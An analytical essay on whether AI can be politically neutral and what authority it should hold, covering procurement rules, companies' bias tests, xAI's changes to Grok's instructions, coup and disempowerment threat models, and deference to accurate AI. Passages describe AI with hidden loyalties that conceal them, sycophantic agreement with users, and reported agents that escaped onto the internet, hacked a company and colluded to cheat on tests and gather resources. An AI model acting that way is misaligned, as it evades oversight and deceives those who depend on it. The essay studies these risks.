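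People can also approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues studied questions about values partly for this reason, and they expect people to give lower ratings to misleading arguments from their opponents. This check may often work, but it would fail where both sides share a mistaken belief. For example, many of the economic beliefs that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested were popular with the public but rejected by most economists.

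Neutrality also makes it harder for an AI to settle disputes. The balanced answers set out both cases and acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree. An answer like that might help the council think, but it would not settle where to build. If the system recommended North, it would risk losing the equal approval that had made it neutral.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible for any speaker, human or machine. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and declining to act favours whoever is already stronger. Even a commitment to hear all sides rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. No one could confirm that a model was fully neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Even a model that was neutral on average could give a biased answer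 to a particular person.

These arguments count against perfect neutrality, but some models can still be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it.

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds useful information |
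| Avoidance | Giving a related fact instead of an answer | The fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and parties alike | Leaves no room for personal needs |
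| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own politics | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | Publishing a model's overall leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different leanings | People get contradictory answers |

Some of these kinds of neutrality conflict. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested adapted to a conservative questioner, which comes close to reflective neutrality but violates uniform neutrality. A company can therefore call its model neutral in one sense while a critic truthfully says it is not neutral in another.

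Fisher and colleagues also tried their scheme on existing models. GPT-4o gave a range of views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, which was the behaviour they wanted. But GPT-4o had also labelled the responses, and it agreed with human annotators only 75% of the time on a small sample. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, users rated OpenAI's models the most slanted.

### From presidential order to contract clause

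On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to the order as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The only example in that passage is a set of policies that the president's opponents tend to support. The order does allow developers to build in partisan judgments if a user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

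In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Suppliers must provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also request the model's hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. Agencies can cancel a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

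Agencies have applied the neutrality requirement in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, spent much of 2026 revising a standard clause on AI. Suppliers objected that they often resell models they do not control. A coalition of contractors said its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

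The GSA's final clause on AI acquisition took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA removed a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The next day, the Pentagon took the opposite approach. It said in a memo that compliance with the White House's principles was mandatory, and supplied template wording for contracts.

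Supporters of the rules have a reasonable case, because the government is a customer and doesn't want to pay for a product that quietly inserts someone's politics into official work. The budget office also argues that the rules will make AI more trustworthy. Even Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that criticised earlier drafts, said "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

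In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), McSherry objects that nobody knows what "ideological content" means, so officials could apply the label to whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but still left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was.

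The demands for documents seem easier to defend than the neutrality standard. An agency can read a model's hidden instructions without first agreeing on a definition of ideology, and officials from either party would find the instructions useful.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

The companies that sell these models have also published tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains the commercial reason plainly: people will use ChatGPT to learn only "if they trust ChatGPT to be objective". Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* describes the method. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded from five political perspectives. Another language model then checked the answers for five faults:

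- dismissing the user's view
- inflaming the user's language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The company found almost no bias in answers to calmly worded questions and a moderate amount in answers to emotionally charged ones. Stray and colleagues likewise found that people approved less of answers to charged questions. But the 30% figure measures progress against OpenAI's own list of faults, and someone who thinks a fair answer must include the best argument for each side might have written a different list.

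Anthropic compares a model's answers to paired requests from opposing political perspectives, and uses its own model, Claude, to grade them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded answers to 250 of the same prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A company could therefore change a model's score by changing the grader, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

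Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for defining their terms loosely, assuming all political disagreement is between American liberals and conservatives, and not asking people what they think of the answers. But a company can quickly rerun an automated test whenever it updates a model. A survey of 7,000 people takes much longer, and its results may describe a model the company has already replaced.

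### Would a certificate of neutrality add to an AI's authority?

A supplier could advertise that its model had passed a federal assessment, even though the American rules do not create a public seal of approval. That claim might well increase people's trust. Warnings of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, so reassurance might make it more persuasive to people who already suspect it of bias. Stray and colleagues also found that people who approved of an answer were more likely to trust the model and want to use it again. Neither result shows that a certificate would add to the effect of the answers themselves.

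The effect of certifying a model as politically neutral would probably depend on who issued the certificate. A Democrat who heard that the Trump administration had certified a model as free of "woke" bias might conclude that it leaned right. A certificate from one party's administration could raise a model's standing with that party's supporters and lower it with everyone else.

A certificate that both parties accepted might give a model more authority, and could also mislead more people. The council might buy a model that had been certified for writing balanced essays about abortion and gun control, then ask it to choose between North and South. The essays would not have tested whether the model could forecast emergency admissions or shown how it weighed distance against need. Residents could easily take the certificate as an endorsement of the choice, and an official who rejected the recommendation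 would seem to be rejecting a neutral judge.

Fisher and colleagues propose a more modest "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on different kinds of issue and where they might come from. This would give residents specific reasons to question an answer. Researchers could compare the label with the certificate by showing people from the losing district the same recommendation with a certificate, a nutrition label, or neither, and then offering them a chance to appeal. If fewer people appealed after seeing the certificate, even when the recommendation contained an obvious mistake, the certificate would be giving the AI undeserved authority.

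## Who gains power when an AI is believed to be neutral?

Suppose the company that supplies the hospital system adds a hidden instruction to favour districts where its parent company owns land. The system picks North, and residents of both districts assume that an impartial machine compared their needs. The company gains power over the city because nobody sees a reason to check. The same assumption can also benefit officials who want to avoid blame for an unpopular decision, and anyone in an argument whose position the system's output supports.

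The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In 2025 people at xAI repeatedly changed its instructions on political subjects. The changes soon became public, mainly because their effects were obvious.

### Asking Grok to settle an argument

Since March 2025, users of X have been able to bring Grok into a public conversation by tagging it, often with a question such as "is this true?". *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 of these requests from the first three months. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%. Users wanted Grok to check a claim in 17.8% of requests, and wanted its opinion or help with a debate in another 12.5%.

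Grok almost always gives a verdict. *Fact-check?* (2026) collected its answers about 24,439 posts that users had questioned. Grok rated 40.0% of the posts "true", 37.9% "false" and 20.0% "mixed", and declined to answer for only 2.1%. Bobek and colleagues cite another study's finding that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time, though that figure doesn't show who was wrong when they disagreed.

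Few people seem to rely on Grok regularly to judge disputes. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users asked it only once, and that its replies usually reached small audiences. None of these studies measured how often the losing side accepted Grok's verdict, which would be the best evidence of authority. Whoever controls Grok's instructions probably has a little influence over many small disputes.

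### How xAI changed Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company can change the chatbot's political answers within minutes by editing this prompt, without retraining the model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several such changes.

In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction by asking Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and telling it to show its reasoning. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, said Musk was not involved, and reversed the change.

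In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to tighten that process, publish Grok's system prompts and monitor its answers around the clock.

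Over the 4 July weekend, xAI officially changed Grok's instructions, directing it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 8 July, Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

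Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI later apologized, blamed a software update on 7 July, and said it had removed the code responsible. Outsiders could read the published instruction but had to rely on xAI's account of the code.

Musk released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that xAI admitted the model sided with what Musk "might have said on a topic". On 12 July the company added an instruction, reproduced in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), that answers must come from independent analysis and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A model may therefore adopt its owner's views without a published instruction to do so, and in that case reading the prompt would not reveal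 the bias.

The line about politically incorrect claims also reappeared in a Grok 4 prompt that *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces. The same prompt allows Grok to pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on political questions. xAI could sincerely regard both instructions as neutral, while its critics saw the first as partisan.

### How much control did Musk have?

Some changes to Grok's answers followed complaints from Musk. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his favourite causes.

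The New York Times tested the changes more systematically by putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its system prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Musk could easily change Grok's politics but could not control them precisely. Hall found that Americans who compared models released by late that summer still considered Grok the most left-wing.

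xAI has since launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared it with Wikipedia and found that its articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament cited a smaller share of high-quality sources. Its entries on Keir Starmer, Britain's Labour prime minister, and Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, gave more prominence to alleged controversies. The researchers examined these two because they differed so much from Wikipedia's versions, so they are weak evidence of a general partisan pattern.

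Later changes to Grok have been harder to detect. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with AI systems from six companies. Scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a political question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Grok's average position stayed about the same, so an ordinary test of political slant would have missed the change.

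Small changes are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a model recommends a certain policy in a share *p*₁ of its answers, and its owner quietly changes that share to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about this many answers from before the change and the same number from after it:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

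If the share rises from 50% to 90%, 17 answers of each kind are enough. If it rises only to 55%, the tester needs about 1,560 of each. A researcher can automate that many questions but must have asked the first set before the change. A resident who consults a chatbot twice a month has almost no chance of noticing the change.

### One supplier for millions of people

Political slant is harder for rivals to see in a chatbot than in a newspaper, because the chatbot company sends a separate answer to each user. Timoneda notes that OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, and that they can change their chatbots' answers without notice or any outside check on the answers' political content.

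If 4 million of the 10 million voters in an election consult the same assistant, and its slant leads one in 100 of them to switch from one candidate to the other, 40,000 votes change sides. The margin between the candidates moves by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points, which could decide a close race. If the 4 million are instead split equally among ten assistants with equally strong slants, six towards one candidate and four towards the other, most of the effect cancels out and the margin moves by only 0.16 points.

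Competition among suppliers therefore limits this kind of power only if their products lean in different directions. Most tests have found that popular American models lean the same way. On abortion, however, Timoneda found large differences in how they treat users:

| System | Treatment of users who asked about abortion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Took a position and matched it to each user's politics |
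| Google's Gemma | Refused to take a position with anyone |
| Anthropic's Claude | Answered strong conservatives 35% of the time and almost nobody else |
| xAI's Grok | Agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

An assistant that agrees with everyone might not move the margin at all, though its company could gain loyal customers on both sides.

### Cover for officials and ridicule for critics

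The council can tell residents of South that the system chose North. If the residents complain to the supplier, the supplier can reply that the council wrote the question. This leaves the residents with no obvious person to hold responsible.

It is doubtful that this protects officials, since following an algorithm did not keep the judge in Ozer and colleagues' experiment from being blamed. But that experiment involved a single judge and a visible death. An official may find it easier to avoid blame for a hospital that was never built, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved.

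An AI's apparent neutrality can also help whichever side it supports by making opponents look unreasonable. Someone who disputes a rival councillor's plan is taking part in politics, but if the plan came from a calculation seen as impartial, they can look self-interested or bad at maths. The subpostmasters faced this problem when their word conflicted with Horizon's records. On X, users can ask Grok a question in front of the person they are arguing with, and any benefit goes to whoever its answer supports. The size of this effect is unknown, and critics can still argue back, as people did after reading that ChatGPT was biased.

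### Losing the people who could decide without it

If the council believes its system is impartial and accurate, it may see little reason to keep planners who can check the results. Suppose its planning team cost £500,000 a year and the system costs £200,000. The council dismisses the team, and rebuilding it would cost £900,000 in recruitment and lost records. Returning to human planners would then cost £2.4 million over three years (£900,000 + 3 × £500,000), or £800,000 a year. The supplier could raise its price to nearly four times the original before the council would save money by leaving. The supplier could also change how the system weighs distance and need, and the council might no longer employ anyone able to notice.

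Newsrooms show how an organisation could hand its judgment to an AI without deciding to. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews 209 works, mostly about AI and journalism, and concludes that editorial judgment gradually moves from journalists to language models as journalists build the models into their routines. The models write in the publication's own voice, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for the result. The technology companies that supply the models and distribute the news also gain power over the newsroom.

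The review collects concerns and case studies but does not measure how much judgment newsrooms have lost. Some of this dependence would arise even if nobody considered the tool neutral, because it is cheap. A reputation for neutrality makes the problem worse mainly by making human checks seem unnecessary.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that very capable AI could let a small group take control of a country, even an established democracy. Forethought's summary of their argument, *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. The summary concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

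People who plan an ordinary coup need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

A reputation for neutrality matters most when an AI is secretly loyal to someone. No army would knowingly buy drones that were loyal to their manufacturer, but it might buy them if it believed they had no loyalties. A president with an openly loyal robot army would not need anyone to think it neutral. The February instruction to Grok that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism was a crude and minor example of hidden favouritism. Users exposed it by asking Grok to explain itself, which might not work on a model trained to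 hide its loyalty.

Such a plot would probably not be easy. The New York Times test suggests that xAI's instructions could not move all of Grok's answers in one direction, and a coup would require far more reliable control. Loyal parts of the government would probably have capable AI too. The plotters would also have to trust their systems with enough power to overthrow a state, with few people to keep those systems in check. If the AI had its own aims, the plotters might be giving power to it instead of to themselves.

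### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control of society without anyone seizing it. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them reasons to consider people's wishes. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over more of these roles. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less to fear from a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives could cause this loss of control even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any hostile AI, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

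AI companies and their owners would probably gain power first, though if people handed enough decisions to AI, there might be no human in charge. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes a similar fear that in a few years or decades "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But people losing their jobs and influence might strike, sue or vote for restrictions. There are already signs of resistance. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

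But people can oppose a local data centre and still rely on AI at work. They may also organise more readily against an obvious opponent than against a tool that seems to take no side, so a reputation for neutrality could delay the resistance that critics expect.

### When the AI has aims of its own

The person who writes a system's instructions may not control it either. Developers train a model by rewarding good answers, but it can learn something slightly different from what they wanted. In a mild political example described by Timoneda, human raters tend to prefer answers they agree with, so models learn to agree with users, perhaps without anyone intending it.

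In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that the same weakness would be disastrous in AI far more capable than people. They expect such systems to pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones. An AI with unintended aims would benefit from a reputation for having no aims, since people would give it more access and check it less. If the company called the system neutral, it would be making an honest mistake.

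Recent incidents show that AI agents can act against their makers' wishes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount how OpenAI agents escaped onto the internet and hacked another company in July 2026, and how groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The evaluator METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. This behaviour is good evidence that the agents had unintended aims, but not that they wanted political power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that the law should treat some AI systems as centres of power, whether or not they have anything like intentions, because these systems already shape what people know and what choices people have.

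### The November 2026 dispute over handing over control

In November 2026, leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give some decisions to AI that is much more intelligent than they are. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over such decisions. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

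According to Mills, supporters of handing control to AI argue that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. This argument rests more on competence than on neutrality, but it makes critics look irrational, as a claim of neutrality does. It also leaves open who would choose the AI's goals.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood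 by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject.

Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to many public decisions. Ranking hospital sites, for example, is a task, but it becomes a form of government if the council always builds on the site the system ranks first.

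Rival executives took the opportunity to defend human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that society should not accept a "handover", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of repeating such slogans without changing their products. These companies were all competing for customers, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, so their public statements are weak evidence of what they would do.

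Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over the running of society. Ball told an audience at Harvard that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they "agree it is good", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a version of the lecture published by OpenAI, Ball notes that the views are personal and not necessarily the company's.

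It is unclear how many people support a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of people in AI safety do. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, and the figure does not come from a survey. Williams doubts Amodei's denial, partly because other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

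In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks when most of humanity would have consented to such a regime. This is Teslo's main objection, and it does not depend on the number. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover but have no better plan for superintelligent AI. The only better alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not to build it.

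### What stands in the way?

Users can easily check an answer by asking a rival model. Anyone who asks GPT and Gemma the same question about abortion will see that their developers disagree about what a neutral assistant should do. But a resident cannot make their council consult a second system, and comparing models does not reveal a bias they share.

Partisan distrust can also limit a company's influence, as the warnings about ChatGPT's politics did, especially when the owner's politics are as well known as Musk's. However, such distrust mainly protects people who dislike the owner.

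A lawsuit made public a slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Castro reports that more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Such disclosures can protect against hidden instructions only if employees know what their company is doing. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. If companies come to need fewer engineers, fewer people will be able to notice a hidden instruction and report it.

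Slow institutions offer some protection too. Albania's delay in putting its AI minister to work gave journalists and prosecutors time to examine the people behind it. But slowness also makes mistakes harder to undo, as the subpostmasters found.

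## Does being right more often give an AI a claim to rule?

People who favour handing public decisions to AI argue mainly that it will decide better than people do. The evidence for this is stronger than it was a year ago. In autumn 2026, a mathematician working with an AI proved the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, and another AI solved hard diagnostic cases more than twice as often as physicians did. AI has earned part of its reputation. But a claim to rule also requires that an AI that succeeds on checkable questions can be trusted on political ones, and that knowing better gives it a right to decide. Present evidence for the first claim is weak, although it could become stronger. The second is false as a general rule, even though a leading theory of authority gives it some support.

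### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note but no paper, and the proof itself is code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic.

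The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day and got the same result, and several separately written checking programs accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules, which all compiled without errors.

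Nobody had to trust Claude to accept this result. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but others could repeat them without it. Mathematicians believed the proof because they could test it, so the most impressive thing an AI has helped to do is a poor example of deference to AI.

The checking programs could not establish that the proof addressed the right question, so people had to do that separately. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. A council that asks an AI which district "should" get a hospital has no such statement to check the answer against.

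Mathematicians can also count an AI's failures. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Figures like these are a starting point for deciding how far to trust the model's next uncertified proof.

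### Diagnosing hard cases

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, but researchers can compare a diagnosis with the one that doctors eventually established. On 22 October Microsoft published a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on simulated patients. The system had to ask for information, order tests and revise its opinion as results arrived. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

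| Share of cases diagnosed correctly | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would usually bring in specialists for a very difficult case. The simulation also had no real patients, so it could not show whether anyone would have recovered faster. Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians in a study at a Boston hospital. Still, the gap is large, and a doctor who dismissed such a system's opinion on a baffling case would need a good reason.

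Even when a diagnosis is certain, the patient still has to decide what to do about it. Two patients with the same cancer and the same odds may reasonably choose differently between an operation that could add five years and a quieter life without it. An AI system could give both of them the odds, but neither has to accept the choice it recommends.

### How far does success on checkable questions carry over?

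An AI's skill at proving theorems and diagnosing rare diseases may not carry over to politics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

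Training probably works better for mathematics than for politics, because a program can check millions of attempted proofs and reward the successful ones, but nobody can grade millions of city budgets. If so, people who judge a model's political ability by its record in mathematics will tend to overestimate it.

The gap may not last. Kapoor and colleagues call their results a first attempt, expect AI to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The case against AI rule therefore should not rest entirely on the weaknesses of current systems.

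Better models would not remove another difference between politics and research. The reviewers who rejected the agents' papers presumably had roughly similar ideas of what good research looks like, while citizens often disagree about the standard for judging a policy. djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that mathematics is cumulative and that a theorem stays proved. But a council can properly reverse last year's budget because residents now want something different, even if nobody made an error in the first one.

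The inference works for some parts of political questions. Councils rely on forecasts of emergency admissions, tax receipts and building costs, and can check their accuracy a year later. A council could compare an AI's forecasts with those of its own planners and give the AI more weight where it did better. Such a record would be a much sounder basis for trust than a mathematical prize.

### A budget with two kinds of question in it

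Suppose the city's council has £2 million a year to spend on either extra ambulance crews or home visits to frail older people. People saved by the ambulances would live another 40 years on average, and people saved by the visits another eight. The council's analysts and an AI system agree about the ambulances but disagree about the visits.

| Forecast by | Lives saved a year, ambulances | Lives saved a year, home visits | Years of life saved, ambulances | Years of life saved, home visits |
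|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 4 | 3 | 160 | 24 |
| AI system | 4 | 10 | 160 | 80 |

According to the analysts' figures, ambulances save both more lives and more years of life, so the council hardly has to think about values. But suppose the AI's forecast is the accurate one, and home visits save more lives while ambulances save more years of life. The council then has to decide which matters more. The more accurate forecast makes the decision harder because it reveals a disagreement about values that the analysts' figures had hidden.

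If the AI simply answers "home visits", it has counted lives and ignored their length. It might have good arguments for doing so, but its forecasting record is not evidence that those arguments are right.

### Should the AI's answer replace the council's own reasons?

The case for deferring completely on the factual part is stronger than it first seems. If an adviser is reliably more accurate than you are, compromising between its judgment and yours will tend to make you less accurate than deferring would. Lange presents this as the track-record argument, philosophers' name for a line of reasoning that goes back to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski.

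Suppose the council asks which of two options would save more lives, and the AI answers such questions correctly 90% of the time and a human analyst 70%. An analyst who always follows the AI will be right 90% of the time. One who tosses a coin to choose between the AI's answer and their own will be right only 80% of the time. Lange calls this argument for complete deference "AI Preemptionism".

Lange rejects it, arguing that familiar objections to deferring to human experts become more serious with AI. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so people assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It also shows no hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasoning without getting any other in return. Lange instead defends the total evidence view, which treats the AI's answer as one weighty reason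 among others.

The two views usually recommend the same action, as a calculation shows. Assume that before anyone gives an opinion the two options are equally likely to be the better one, and that the advisers make their mistakes independently. If one analyst disagrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is right is:

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

The council should still follow the AI, though with less confidence than its 90% record would suggest. But if three analysts all disagree with it, the chance becomes:

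(0.9 × 0.3³) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3³ + 0.1 × 0.7³) = 41%

Now the council should go with the analysts, even though each is much less reliable than the AI. A council that had let the AI's answer replace all its other evidence would never find this out. In practice, analysts tend to make the same mistakes because they share data and training, so it would take more of them to outweigh the AI.

Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule. A person should defer to a proven AI by default but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations, each of which could arise in the budget dispute:

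| When to withhold deference | Example |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the area where the AI has proved itself | The council asks whether to count lives or years |
| Evidence suggests bias or repeated errors | Past forecasts have always exaggerated the benefits of home visits |
| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | A second forecasting system favours ambulances |
| The person has evidence the AI plausibly did not consider | A paramedic knows that a bridge to the villages is about to close |

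The part of the dispute about values falls entirely within the first situation. Lange's rule therefore allows the council to rely on the forecast but gives it no reason to defer to the recommendation.

The fourth is easier to abuse. A councillor who dislikes the forecast can nearly always think of something the AI might have missed, and people already tend to follow advice that suits them. The rule would work better if the councillor had to give the AI the new evidence and see whether the forecast changed, which is one option Lange suggests.

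Lange also thinks few current systems meet the conditions for default deference, which are sustained accuracy in a defined area, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to notice when something has gone wrong. Some medical imaging systems come close, but a general-purpose chatbot that a council consults about its budget does not, even if it has done well in mathematics.

### Can an AI be an expert?

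Some philosophers go further and deny that an AI can be an expert at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack however accurate their predictions are. On this view, a person who uses an AI skilfully can form a "hybrid" with it, which may be both an expert and an authority. People's obligation to rely on superior knowledge would then be an obligation to rely on the hybrid.

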